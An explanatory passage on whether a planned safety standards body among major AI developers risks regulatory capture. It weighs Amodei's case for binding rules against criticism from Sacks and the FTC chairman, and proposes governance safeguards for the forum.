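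Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could also turn their own practices into rules. They were already discussing their planned standards body before Dario Amodei publicly called in September for the industry to coordinate, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. If a standard required a logging system that all three already use, they would have little to change, while others might have to rebuild their products. Fixed costs would also favor large companies. A $2 million annual audit would take 0.01% of annual revenue at a company that brings in $20 billion, but 20% at one that brings in $10 million.

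Ya Libnan reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November proposals for mandatory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

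Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply. This is a reasonable answer to free-riding, since a developer that pays for safety when its rivals don't may lose business to them. But a law that solves this problem can still favour the companies that can best afford to comply, so Sacks could be right about its effects even if Amodei is sincere. Exempting small developers altogether would go too far, because downloadable models with few safeguards can also cause serious harm.

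A forum can reduce the danger without opening every confidential discussion. It could publish its admission criteria, base fees on revenue, and let deployers and smaller developers vote on reporting standards. It should also keep the engineers who exchange findings separate from the staff who lobby for legislation. When a weakness may affect other companies' agents, the forum should warn those companies whether or not they are members. It could publish how many warnings it sent to non-members and how long they took to arrive, so that outsiders could check whether members were using the forum against competitors.
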